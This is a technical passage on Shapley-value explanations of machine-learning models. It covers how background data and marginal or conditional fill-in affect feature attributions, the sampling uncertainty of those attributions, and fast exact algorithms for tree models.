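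These averages differ slightly from the exact values, which are 1 and 0 for the mean input. The signs change from one background to another, but $x_1$ has the larger mean absolute value in every row. We can't rank the features by their signed values under the three neutral backgrounds, because the two values must sum to zero there and so are equal in size. The last two rows nearly agree, so in this case real data near $f_0$ can replace a perfect simulation.

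The loan example shows how narrow a neutral background can be. With the four kinds of applicant in equal numbers, the scores are 0, 1, 2 and 5, and the mean is 2. Only applicants with a steady job and debts score exactly 2, so they make up the whole background. For the applicant who scores 5, the job gets 0 and the absence of debt gets 3, compared with 1.75 and 1.25 against the full population. Averaged over all four kinds of applicant, the mean absolute value is 1.25 for both features, whereas against the full population it was 1.5 for the job and 1 for debt. Each applicant's values add up to the same total against either background, but the job is no longer the larger feature because everyone with an average score has one.

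Some models also have few predictions near their average, such as a classifier that gives nearly everyone a probability close to 0 or 1. Hentschel acknowledges this and recommends using a wider window for such models and reporting how far the background's mean prediction is from $f_0$. Getting the same background every time is useful, but it isn't evidence that the background is good, since an all-black image is just as reproducible.

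### Does the question settle the background?

Hentschel calls this background canonical. Pliatsika argues that researchers should stop looking for a single correct Shapley value and instead treat the purpose of an explanation as one of its inputs. Sarpong and Commey likewise argue that every attribution method rests on assumptions, and that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct. These positions are closer than they sound, because Hentschel calls the background canonical for only one question and builds others for different questions, such as a background of cases near a cutoff to explain why the model rejected someone.

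It is still disputed whether a clearly stated question leaves only one background. Hentschel argues that the background follows once the question specifies a reference prediction, but the paper's own example suggests otherwise. In that example, the input $(0, 0)$ is average on both features and has a prediction of 1, and the question is why the prediction isn't 2. Against the whole population, $x_1$ gets −1 and $x_2$ gets 0, since $x_2$ is exactly average. Against the neutral cases, whose mean $x_2$ is about 0.56, $x_1$ gets about −0.44 and $x_2$ gets about −0.56. The reference prediction is 2 both times, but $x_1$ matters more in the first explanation and $x_2$ matters more in the second. The question "Why is this below average?" could call for a comparison with people in general or with the neutral cases, who are people whose predictions are average.

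The average prediction depends on the scale. If a model gives two people probabilities of 0.5 and 0.99, the mean probability is 0.745, but the mean of their log-odds, converted back to a probability, is about 0.91. Hentschel uses raw classifier scores, which resemble log-odds, because this keeps the attributions for different classes consistent. That is a good reason, but an analyst who explains probabilities would get different neutral cases.

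A question can rule out most backgrounds and still leave more than one reasonable choice. All-zero inputs are a poor fit for almost any question about loans, as is the full population for "Why was I rejected?" But all accepted applicants, only those similar to the person asking, and applicants at the cutoff are all reasonable backgrounds for that question, and they can produce different feature rankings.

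### The objection that explanations become arbitrary

Someone who can choose the background might keep trying different ones until they find an explanation they like. Watson gives three replies to this objection. If no cases meet the chosen conditions, that is informative in itself. If only a few do, the estimates will be unstable, and a proper statistical test should reveal this. And if people have to state their choices openly, others can challenge them.

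The first two replies help only when data are scarce. In the hiring example, the employer could have thousands of files from each group, and the features would still swap places with almost no sampling error. The third reply is stronger, but it depends on people disclosing what they chose.

The linearity of global values also limits how much the choice of background can change them. If a feature raises the score in every comparison, no reweighting of the baselines can make its value negative. But the limits are often wide, as they were for debt status in the loan example.

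The choice of backgrounds in another of Watson's examples seems more doubtful. Two patients, Bert and Ernie, have identical medical data and the same high predicted risk that their diabetes will progress. Bert would rather eat less fat and Ernie fewer carbohydrates, so Watson uses a different background to explain each patient's prediction. Bert's explanation attributes 94.9 to body mass index and 29.2 to blood pressure, while Ernie's attributes 42.6 and 66.9. Watson presents this as a strength, because each explanation points to a change the patient is willing to make. But the patients' tastes have no effect on how much the model's prediction would fall if either of them lost weight. A doctor could show both patients both explanations and let them weigh the diets for themselves.

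Merrick and Taly let the person who receives the explanation choose the background, but in practice the background is often a bank's choice or a software default. An applicant who asks why the bank turned them down needs a different background from an auditor who asks what the model relies on, and the bank may prefer a third that makes its model look fair. If the bank has to fix the question and the background before computing any values, it can't pick a background after seeing the results, though it could still pick one whose results it can guess.

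## Should absent features be drawn independently of the present ones?

Most of the results so far use marginal fill-in, but the same background also allows conditional fill-in. If the applicant is 35 and only age is present in the coalition, marginal fill-in takes the absent features from any background applicant, and conditional fill-in only from those who are also 35. The two value functions are

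$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim B}\big[f(x_S, z_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim B}\big[f(z)\,\big|\,z_S = x_S\big].$$

Sundararajan and Najmi describe the conditional version as a filter that starts with every row of the data and, each time a feature joins the coalition, removes the rows that differ from $x$ on that feature. The coalition's worth is the model's average prediction over the remaining rows. The model therefore runs only on real rows, whereas marginal fill-in runs it on composite inputs.

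The marginal and conditional versions differ only in how they divide the same total, $f(x)$ minus the background's mean prediction, among the features. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional version but approximated it with the marginal one, which is much easier to compute. Researchers have argued ever since about whether the marginal version is better than the conditional one.

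### The moving company again

Merrick and Taly's moving company example shows the difference with two features. The table lists the company's applicants and the recommendations of two models, where 1 means "hire".

| Male | Good lifter | Share of applicants | Model that hires all men | Model that hires men who lift well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
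| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The first model ignores lifting. To explain why it recommends a man who lifts well, we need the worth of four coalitions.

| Features present | Marginal fill-in | Conditional fill-in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sex | 1 | 1 |
| Lifting | 0.9 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs, where the applicant lifts well and the sex is filled in. Marginal fill-in draws the sex from all applicants, 90% of whom are men, while conditional fill-in draws it only from those who lift well, all of whom are men.

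Under marginal fill-in, sex adds 0.1 in either order and lifting adds nothing, so their Shapley values are 0.10 and 0. Under conditional fill-in, whichever feature comes first adds 0.1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.05. Merrick and Taly object that equal values make the model look as if it used both features equally, when it uses only sex.

The second model is the one from the earlier example whose Shapley values depended on the background. The middle row of the table adds conditional fill-in.

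| Background and fill-in | Worth of none | Sex only | Lifting only | Both | Value of sex | Value of lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company data, marginal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Company data, conditional | 0.5 | 0.556 | 1 | 1 | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| Uniform, either fill-in | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The uniform background needs only one row because its features are independent. Whether someone lifts well is unrelated to their sex in this background, so filtering by one doesn't change the distribution of the other. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that the two fill-ins agree whenever the background's features are independent. For this second model, changing the background moves the value of sex by 0.325, while switching fill-ins on the company's data moves it by only 0.022.

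### Which identities survive

Averaging single-baseline games doesn't work directly for conditional fill-in, because the baselines' weights change from one coalition to the next. Lifting gets zero against every baseline in the first model, so no fixed weighting of the baselines can produce its conditional value of 0.05.

Mixing backgrounds fails for the same reason. If a lender pools applicants from two regions, the region with more matches for a coalition gets more weight in that coalition. The pooled values are then generally not a weighted average of the regional values, and they can fall outside the range of the single-baseline values.

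The sum rule still holds because the total is the same. The values can also still be averaged over the foreground, so a lender can combine the values for different groups of explained applicants if the background is fixed. The values are still linear in the model too. Sundararajan and Najmi give an apparent counterexample, but the set of players differs between their games. They explain $y^2$, $x$ and $y^2 + x$ for a very rare input, $(5,5)$, and give $y$ the values 22.5, 0 and 13.25. In the first game $y$ is the only player, and in the second it isn't a player. If both features are players in all three games, $y$ gets 11.25, 2 and 13.25, and the first two values add up to the third, as linearity requires.

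Conditional fill-in also needs background cases that match the explained input. In the earlier loan example, everyone in the foreground had a steady job and nobody in the background did. Once the job feature is present, no background rows match, so the conditional values don't exist. This seriously limits comparisons between very different populations.

### The case for marginal fill-in

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) defends marginal fill-in with a causal argument. It distinguishes a person's real attributes from the values a program receives as inputs. Observing that an applicant lifts well is evidence that the applicant is a man, but typing "good lifter" into a form doesn't change the entry for sex. If we want to know how the program's inputs affect its output, we should set the present features to their values in $x$ and let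 the absent ones vary as they normally do. Marginal fill-in does this without requiring any knowledge of how the attributes affect one another in the real world.

Janzing and colleagues use the example of the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, with two binary features that are always equal and are 1 half the time. For the input $(1,1)$, conditional fill-in attributes 1/4 to each feature, even though $x_2$ has no effect on the output. Marginal fill-in attributes 1/2 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. They conclude that SHAP's marginal approximation was already right, and that researchers who try to improve it by estimating conditional distributions are making it worse.

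The problem also occurs with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of the ten available features. Conditional fill-in gave credit to the other seven too. Chen, Janizek and colleagues found the same in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), using a linear model that predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index, which the model didn't use, to the list of features to explain, it got credit and the other features became relatively less important.

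### The case for staying near the data

Marginal fill-in creates some composite inputs that could never occur. In the moving company's data, no woman lifts well, yet the marginal values for the first model depend on what it would recommend for a woman who does. Suppose the company switched to a model that recommends hiring anyone who is male or lifts well. Every applicant in the data would get the same recommendation as before, and the conditional values would stay the same. But the marginal values for a man who lifts well would change from 0.10 and 0 to 0.05 each.

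Frye and colleagues make this argument in terms of the data manifold, the region of feature space where real data lie. Many formulas can agree everywhere on the manifold and differ elsewhere. Conditional fill-in gives them all the same explanation, while marginal fill-in can give each a different one. A model also gets no training data off the manifold, so its predictions there may be meaningless.

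Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*, give an example in which marginal fill-in ranks two features in opposite orders for two formulas that agree on all real data. Suppose $x_1$ is always twice $x_2$, as when a dataset records the same quantity in two units, and both have a mean of zero. The formulas $10x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + 19x_2$ then both equal $21x_2$ for every real case. For the input $(2,1)$, marginal fill-in gives the features 20 and 1 under the first formula and 2 and 19 under the second. Conditional fill-in gives each feature 10.5 under both. A defender of marginal fill-in could reply that the formulas respond differently if someone changes one input alone, but nobody could do that here without corrupting the data.

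Frye and colleagues also tested both methods on a task where they knew what the explanation should be. They generated datasets of 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, the features are either all near 0 or all near 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features are near the opposite value from the rest. A tree-based outlier detector classified every point correctly. They counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless the first five features had the five largest Shapley values.

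Marginal fill-in got about a quarter of the explanations wrong when the data had very little noise and about two thirds wrong at the highest noise level. Conditional fill-in made far fewer errors. The composites caused marginal fill-in's errors because combining a point near 0 with a baseline near 1 creates an artificial outlier, even if the first five features agree with one another. This is good evidence that composites can distort explanations, but the setup gave conditional fill-in an advantage. Frye and colleagues had written the formulas for the data themselves, so they could sample from the exact conditional distributions, which are unknown for real data.

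### What conditional fill-in requires

With $d$ features there are $2^d$ coalitions, and each needs its own conditional distribution. Filtering the data for matching rows works for a few yes-or-no features but fails when the values are continuous. If an applicant's exact income, debt and age each appear nowhere else in the data, filtering on any one of them leaves only the applicant's own row. The first feature added is then credited with the whole difference between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction, so averaging over orders gives all three features equal shares. If this happens for every applicant, the features all have the same mean absolute Shapley value.

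Sundararajan and Najmi found that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to produce this result. They also tried accepting rows within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of the explained input on each present feature. They found that the attributions depended on the cutoff and saw no clear way to choose one.

Because of this sparsity, filtering can credit a feature that the model does not use and that is uncorrelated with the features it does use. Zhao and colleagues consider the model $f(x_1,x_2) = 10x_2$ with two independent, mean-zero features and 100 observations. One observation is $(5,1)$, and no other observation shares either value. Filtering gives $x_1$ about 5 of the 10 points, although its true conditional value is zero.

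The alternative to filtering is to fit another model. In their survey of Shapley algorithms, Chen and colleagues describe several ways to do this. One assumes that the features follow a normal distribution, which makes the calculation easy but can be badly wrong. Another trains a generative model to produce plausible values for the absent features. A third uses a surrogate, a second model trained to reproduce the original model's predictions when some of the features are hidden. Chen and colleagues consider the last two most promising, but warn that their errors are hard to measure because the true conditional averages are almost never known.

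*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a problem that would remain even with a perfect estimate, which is that someone has to decide which features count as players. Suppose a model adds a contribution of 4 from feature A to a contribution of 6 from feature B, and the two are independent, so B ranks first. If the dataset also contains an exact copy of B, conditional fill-in splits the 6 points between B and the copy. Each gets 3, and A moves to the top even though the predictions haven't changed. With marginal fill-in, a copy that the model doesn't use gets nothing and B stays first.

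### True to the model or true to the data?

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22", because conditional fill-in requires more modeling, while marginal fill-in requires evaluating the model on impossible inputs. They also argue that Shapley values can be uninformative even when the features are independent and the two methods agree. If a model multiplies $d$ independent features, each with a mean of zero, the average prediction is zero whenever any feature is absent. Each feature then gets $f(x)/d$, even if one value is 100 and another is 0.1. The equal split makes some sense, since replacing any factor with its mean would make the product zero, but it means that a larger value doesn't necessarily get more credit.

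Chen, Janizek and colleagues reply that the two fill-ins serve different purposes. They say that someone who wants to know how a particular model works needs marginal fill-in, which gives an explanation that is "true to the model", while someone who wants to learn about the world through the model needs conditional fill-in, which gives one that is "true to the data". They tested each claim with a linear model.

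The first experiment used Lending Club loans and a logistic regression that predicts default. Each applicant's features were ranked by Shapley value, and up to ten were set to their averages, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This result was guaranteed, because a feature's marginal value in this model is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is exactly how much the log-odds fall when that feature moves to its average. The experiment therefore illustrates what marginal values mean, but doesn't provide independent evidence that applicants should prefer them.

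The second test is more informative. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients, picked 40 at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to select one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others, and ranked the genes by mean absolute Shapley value. At each position in the list, the conditional ranking had recovered more of the 40 than the ranking based on independent draws. Conditional values spread credit among correlated genes, which helps here because the lasso may have selected the wrong one.

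However, an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients across correlated genes, gave similar results with marginal fill-in. Fitting it took seconds, but estimating the quantities needed for the conditional values took six hours on a laptop. A researcher who wants to share credit among correlated features can therefore do so when fitting the model.

Frye and colleagues explain why conditional values can describe the data so well. If a model's predicted probabilities are exactly right, a coalition's conditional worth is the true probability of the outcome given only the features in the coalition. A feature therefore gets credit for how well it helps predict the outcome, whether or not the model uses it. They checked this with a random forest that predicted whether people had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs. The conditional global values agreed with those calculated by retraining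 the forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features. If the model is inaccurate, however, conditional values mix its errors with the correlations in the data.

Marginal fill-in is therefore the better default for a global ranking of the features a model relies on. Conditional fill-in suits ranking features by how much information they carry about the predictions, including features that act as proxies for a protected trait. The two rankings can differ considerably, as the earlier Kendall correlations show.

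### Ruling out impossible composites

A narrower remedy is to keep marginal fill-in but exclude composites that break known rules. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) takes these rules from the database behind the model. In its loan example, one column gives an applicant's age and another gives a life stage (young, middle or older) determined by age. Ordinary marginal fill-in can combine an age of 35 with the life stage "older". With RelShap, once age is in the coalition, life stage must take the matching value, while unconstrained features still come from the background.

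Switching from ordinary marginal fill-in to RelShap changed the feature with the largest attribution for a rejected 35-year-old from life stage to age. Life stage's attribution fell from about 0.23 to exactly zero. Sampling error can't explain the change because Lee and colleagues used every coalition and every background row.

They also built a test in which the model's output depends on whether age is above 50 and has an extra term when age and life stage contradict each other. No real applicant triggers the extra term. They measured how often each method's coalitions contained this contradiction, and which feature got the larger attribution.

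| Method | Coalitions that break the rule | Feature with the larger attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal fill-in | 31.8% | Age less and less often as the extra term grows |
| Estimated conditional fill-in | 4.8% | Life stage for a substantial fraction of cases |
| Composites kept near an estimated manifold | 5.1% | Life stage for a substantial fraction of cases |
| RelShap | 0% | Always age |

The second and third rows show that estimated distributions can still produce impossible inputs. But the test favors RelShap because the extra term affects only methods that break the rule, and RelShap enforces it exactly.

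Lee and colleagues then compared RelShap with ordinary marginal fill-in on nine datasets, using four types of model. On datasets with only the simplest kind of rule, 64% to 74% of ordinary coalitions broke at least one rule. In RelShap's basic mode, the top three features changed by an average Jaccard distance of 0.45, where 0 means the same three features, 0.5 means one was replaced, and 1 means no overlap. This average was only 0.057 above the midpoint of the range they would expect from random changes in the ranking, so the typical effect is smaller than the raw distance suggests. The largest change was on TPC-H, a standard database benchmark, where using the links back to the original tables replaced almost all of the top three.

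Lee and colleagues present RelShap as separate from the dispute over marginal and conditional fill-in, but it shares one of the problems of conditional fill-in. Suppose a model used life stage and ignored age. Fixing age would still fix life stage, so age would get half the credit, just as the unused lifting feature did under conditional fill-in. RelShap also treats its rules as certain, although it infers some of them from the data. In a small dataset where each age happens to occur with only one employment status, it could infer that age determines employment status, and that false rule would change the explanations unless someone noticed it.

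## How many data points are needed, and how uncertain is the result?

The loan example gave the exact share of each kind of applicant. Real foregrounds and backgrounds are usually samples, and another sample would give somewhat different values. Suppose a lender draws $N$ explained inputs at random from $F$ and, separately, $M$ baselines from $B$. The usual estimate of the global value is the average of the local values over all $NM$ pairs:

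$$\hat\Phi_i = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\phi_i(x_j,z_k).$$

This estimate is unbiased, which means its average over all the samples the lender might have drawn is the true $\Phi_i$. A single estimate can still be far from this value, and the likely error depends on $N$ and $M$ separately.

### Why a million pairs aren't a million observations

Pairing each of 1,000 explained inputs with each of 1,000 baselines gives a million local values, but they come from only 2,000 data points. If the background sample happens to contain too many debt-free people, this distorts the comparisons for every explained input, so the errors don't cancel.

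To see how much error each sample contributes, we can split a local value into four parts:

$$\phi_i(x,z) = \Phi_i + g(x) + h(z) + r(x,z).$$

Here $g(x)$ is the difference between $\Phi_i$ and the average local value for $x$ over the whole background. Likewise, $h(z)$ is the difference between $\Phi_i$ and the average for baseline $z$ over the whole foreground, and $r(x,z)$ is whatever remains. The estimate averages $g$ over $N$ inputs, $h$ over $M$ baselines and $r$ over all $NM$ pairs, so $r$ hardly matters in large samples. This leaves

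$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Phi_i) \approx \frac{\sigma_F^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{M},$$

where

$$\sigma_F^2 = \mathrm{Var}_{x\sim F}\big(\mathbb{E}_{z\sim B}[\phi_i(x,z)]\big), \qquad \sigma_B^2 = \mathrm{Var}_{z\sim B}\big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim F}[\phi_i(x,z)]\big).$$

The foreground variance $\sigma_F^2$ measures how much the explained inputs' average local values differ from one another, and the background variance $\sigma_B^2$ does the same for the baselines. An approximate 95% interval is

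$$\hat\Phi_i \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_F^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{M}}.$$

The formula follows from a theorem that Laberge and colleagues take from the theory of U-statistics, which include averages over all pairs from two samples. When both samples have size $M$, the margin should be $1.96\sqrt{(\sigma_F^2+\sigma_B^2)/M}$. Their proposition for this case has an extra factor of one half, which doesn't follow from the theorem. Intervals half as wide would contain the true value only about 67% of the time.

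The lender has to estimate both variances. The foreground variance is easy to estimate because SHAP software returns each explained input's values already averaged over the background. It doesn't return the averages for each baseline, so Laberge and colleagues modified the code to store them. With marginal fill-in, the lender can also get them without changing the code, by explaining the baselines using the foreground sample as the background. Since $\phi_i(z,x) = -\phi_i(x,z)$, this gives each baseline's average with its sign reversed, which doesn't affect the variance.

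### An interval for the loan example

Debt status had a global value of −0.5 when half of the foreground and three quarters of the background were debt-free. Averaged over the background, its local value is 0.5 for debt-free applicants and −1.5 for those with debts, so $\sigma_F^2 = 1$. Averaged over the foreground, its local value is 1 against baselines with debts and −1 against debt-free ones. A quarter of the baselines have debts, so $\sigma_B^2 = 0.75$.

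| Explained inputs | Baselines | Foreground term | Background term | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.0075 | ±0.26 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.0075 | ±0.18 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.00001 | 0.0075 | ±0.17 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.00075 | ±0.08 |

With 1,000 explained inputs and 100 baselines, an estimate of −0.5 has an interval from −0.68 to −0.32. Using a hundred times as many explained inputs would barely narrow the interval, because the background term would stay the same. Using ten times as many baselines would more than halve the interval's width. For a fixed number of pairs, the interval is narrowest when the explained-input term and the background term are equal.

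Treating the 100,000 pairs in the second row as independent would give a margin of ±0.008, which is 22 times too narrow. That margin would be correct if the lender had 100,000 explained inputs and gave each one its own baseline. When data are plentiful and model runs take a lot of compute, using each data point once is therefore much more efficient than forming every pair. This works for the signed global value, but the mean absolute value still needs many baselines for each explained input.

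The foreground term also disappears if the lender wants to describe exactly these 1,000 applicants, and not the population they came from.

Separate intervals for two features aren't enough to judge their ranking, because the same data points affect both values. The lender should apply the formula to the difference between the two features' local values. With 1,000 explained inputs and 100 baselines, the job's value exceeds that of debt status by 3.75, with a margin of ±0.26. Adding the two features' variances as if their errors were independent would give ±0.20.

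### How far results move with the background draw

With a single explained input, only the background term remains. Merrick and Taly compute the interval as the mean plus or minus $1.96\,s/\sqrt{M}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the local values against the individual baselines. If each local value is estimated from random orders, the formula also accounts for that error, as long as each baseline gets a fresh set of orders.

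In their bike-rental forecast, the estimated Shapley value for the hour of the day was −10 rentals with 100 random baselines, with an interval from −36 to 15. The full test set gave an interval from 0.0 to 5.1, so the first estimate probably had the wrong sign. Estimating the hour's value requires a large background because its values against individual baselines are large and nearly cancel. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of baselines, $M$, so a margin of ±5 rentals would require about 2,600 baselines. For the working-day feature, 100 baselines gave an interval from −1 to 12, and about 170 would be enough for ±5. The number of baselines needed can differ more than tenfold between two features of the same prediction, and the easiest way to find it is with a small pilot sample.

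Hentschel measured the effect on rankings using the network that recognizes handwritten digits. Hentschel kept the network and the explained images fixed and drew 1,000 different backgrounds of 100 training images each. On average, two of the resulting pixel rankings had a correlation of 0.96 and shared 92% of their top ten pixels, while the attributions themselves changed by about 10% of their typical size.

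Hentschel's synthetic function, $(x_1-1)^2 + x_2$, provides a check on the variance formula. The second feature has a standard deviation of 1, so its mean over 101 baselines should have a standard error of $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.10. In 1,000 redraws, the standard deviation was 12.6% of a mean absolute value of about 0.80, which is also about 0.10. Hentschel's neutral background does not vary this way, but a different sample of data would produce a different neutral background.

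In *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested larger backgrounds. They trained a neural network to predict deaths from intensive-care records and explained its predictions for 13,476 admissions. For each of several background sizes from 100 to 1,000, they drew 100 random backgrounds and, with each one, ranked 21 variables by their total absolute Shapley value. They divided each ranking into quarters and compared the same quarter between draws, scoring agreement as the number of variables the two versions share divided by the number that appear in either.

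| Background size | Top quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Bottom quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.903 | 0.787 | 0.832 | 0.950 |
| 500 | 0.934 | 0.833 | 0.876 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.936 | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.993 |

Two sets of five variables that differ by one variable get a score of 0.67. If every pair of draws that disagreed on the top five differed by only one variable, a score of 0.903 means that roughly seven in ten pairs agreed. With 1,000 baselines, about eight in ten did. The exact order was less stable. A score based on whether neighboring variables stay next to each other in the same order, where 1 is complete agreement, rose only from 0.43 to 0.64.

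The formula predicts that using ten times as many baselines cuts the variance of the Shapley values by a factor of 10. Yuan and colleagues found that it fell by a factor of 13 for the median variable. The match is only approximate, but they used DeepSHAP, which is an approximation, and measured the variance of absolute values.

In earlier work on the same hospital data, Liu and colleagues found that raising the share of deaths in the background mostly reordered variables in the middle of the ranking. Those variables also move most when the background is replaced with another random sample, so some of the reported changes may be noise.

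### When the top feature changes from run to run

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* reports a study of local rankings on four datasets with five types of model. The researchers explained each test case five times, drawing a new background of 100 rows each time, and compared all ten pairs of runs. They also retrained the models with different random seeds to see whether that changed the explanations more than changing the background did.

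The top feature changed most often for a transformer, a kind of neural network, that predicts whether borrowers will fall seriously behind on their payments. Across 9,000 borrowers, two runs gave different top features in 42.9% of comparisons. For 67.7% of the borrowers, the five runs didn't all give the same top feature. The calculation used all 1,024 coalitions of the model's ten features, so the differences came from the backgrounds. On two smaller datasets, one on credit and one on diabetes, the same type of model had different top features in only 4.4% and 5.9% of comparisons.

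Even in the borrower data, the Shapley values themselves changed little. Several features probably had nearly equal values, so small errors could change their order. A larger background made the ranking more stable, but the improvement was slow. The top three features differed in 49% of comparisons with 100 baselines and in 19% with 1,600.

An extreme case from the smaller credit dataset is an applicant whom the model rated a bad risk with a probability of 0.94. The feature for number of existing credits ranked second in one run and eleventh in another, and no feature was in the top three in more than three of the five runs. Part of this instability came from sampling coalitions, because the model's 16 features form 65,536 coalitions and the calculation used only 1,024 of them. The median applicant in the same data had three features that stayed in the top three in at least four runs.

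Retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than redrawing the background did on the two small datasets, and less on the two large ones. The intervals in this section are for a fixed model, so they don't include variation from retraining, which may be larger than the variation from redrawing the background when the training set is small.

Global values can be steadier than local ones because averaging over the foreground cancels some of the background error, though not the part that all explained inputs share. In an additive model, all of the error is shared because the local value is $g_i(x_i) - g_i(z_i)$, so an unrepresentative background shifts the feature's value by the same amount for every explained input.

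Random errors in the local values also bias mean absolute values upward, because an error in either direction makes a value near zero look larger. Suppose a feature contributes additively and every explained input has exactly the background's mean contribution. The feature's bar should be zero, but with 100 baselines it will average about 8% of the standard deviation of the feature's contribution in the background. The bias is much smaller for features with large local values. The variance formula above doesn't apply to these bars, but the lender can estimate how much they vary by resampling the rows of both samples many times.

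### Clustering and compression

K-means gives much the same cluster centers on every run, so using the centers as the background makes explanations more repeatable. But the centers are a different background from the full data, so the results can agree closely across runs and still be far from the values the full data would give.

The multiplicity study measured this for a decision tree trained on the borrower data. The top three features differed from those of the full training background in 89% of comparisons with 100 cluster centers, but in only 6% with 100 random rows. Ignoring the sizes of the clusters makes the problem worse. Kernel SHAP weights each center by the number of rows it represents, but Permutation SHAP gave every center equal weight in these tests.

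Compressed samples use fewer rows while keeping the original target. In 2025, Baniecki and colleagues proposed "compress then explain", which selects a small set of real rows whose distribution closely matches that of the full data. In the multiplicity study, this reduced disagreement about the transformer's top feature from 42.9% to 32.0% on the borrower data. On the two smaller datasets, disagreement rose slightly, to 4.9% and 7.3%. For the decision tree on the borrower data, the top three features differed from those of the full background in 16% of comparisons, more often than with random rows. Compression therefore can't be expected to beat random sampling every time.

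Many users work with a small background without deliberately choosing one. According to its documentation, SHAP's standard tool for marginal fill-in has a default limit of 100 background rows and takes a subsample if the data contain more. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) state that version 0.52.0, released in May, added a log message when the tool subsamples. Users can raise the limit with the `max_samples` setting. Otherwise, passing in 100,000 background rows gives no more precision than passing in 100.

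### What more data cost

Small backgrounds are common because exact Shapley values take a lot of computation. With $d$ features, a general method must run the model on $2^d$ composite inputs for every pair of data point and baseline. For the 9,000 borrowers, 100 baselines and 1,024 coalitions, that is about 920 million composite inputs, and a single run took about 24 hours on one graphics processor (GPU). Ten more features would multiply the work by about a thousand. Sampling random feature orders avoids this growth because each order needs only $d+1$ model runs per pair, but it adds another source of sampling error. Running time also grows in proportion to the number of baselines, so Yuan and colleagues suggest timing a pilot run with 100 baselines and scaling up from there.

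Shapley values with marginal fill-in can be computed in polynomial time for linear regression, decision trees and the summed scores of tree ensembles. Earlier algorithms for trees needed a background made of individual data rows, but the result from Marzouk and colleagues also covers backgrounds described by a hidden Markov model, a probability model that can represent dependence between features. Conditional values are NP-hard to compute even for a single decision tree with a dataset as background, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. Marginal values are also NP-hard to compute when a tree ensemble outputs the class that most of its trees vote for. A lender can therefore compute exact marginal values for an ensemble's summed score, but may have to approximate them for its majority vote.

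Polynomial-time algorithms can still be slow. For trees, the algorithm in the SHAP package takes time proportional to $N \times M$. PLTreeSHAP, published in 2023, reduced this to $N + M$. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) introduced WOODELF, a faster algorithm of this kind. It uses the fact that a tree's prediction depends only on which leaf an input reaches.

For example, suppose one leaf adds 4 to the prediction for people who are under 55, have a blood sugar of at least 75 and have a cholesterol level below 210. The explained input has an age of 35 and a sugar level of 60, and the baseline has an age of 60 and a sugar level of 80. Both have cholesterol below 210. A composite input reaches the leaf only if its age comes from the explained input and its sugar level comes from the baseline. If age switches from the baseline value to the explained value first,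 the prediction rises by 4, then falls by 4 when sugar switches. If sugar switches first, neither switch changes the leaf's contribution. Averaged over the two orders, the leaf contributes 2 to age, −2 to sugar and 0 to cholesterol.

Any other pair that passes and fails the same three tests gets the same contributions from this leaf. WOODELF therefore doesn't have to go through every pair:

1. Record which tests on the path to each leaf every baseline passes, and count the baselines with each pattern of passes and failures.
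2. Calculate the leaf's contributions for each combination of an explained input's pattern and a baseline's pattern.
3. Average these contributions over the baselines' patterns, weighting by the counts, and store the result for each possible pattern of an explained input.
4. Find each explained input's pattern, look up its stored contributions and add them over all leaves.

Nadel and Wettenstein timed the calculation on two datasets, using 100 trees of depth 6. The fraud data had 472,432 explained inputs and 118,108 baselines. The network-intrusion data had about 3 million explained inputs and 4.9 million baselines, or nearly 15 trillion pairs.

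| Method | Fraud data | Network-intrusion data |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP package (estimated) | 10 days | 8 years |
| PLTreeSHAP | 245 seconds | 44 minutes |
| WOODELF, ordinary processor | 12 seconds | 162 seconds |
| WOODELF, GPU | 10 seconds | 16 seconds |

Deep trees remained a problem because the preparatory work grew roughly as $3^D$ with the tree's depth $D$. *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) reduced this to roughly $2^D$ by exploiting regularities in the table of contributions. On the fraud data with trees of depth 12, this cut the running time from 58 minutes to under 2 minutes. With 50 gigabytes of memory, the new version handled depths up to 21, while the old one ran out of memory beyond 15.

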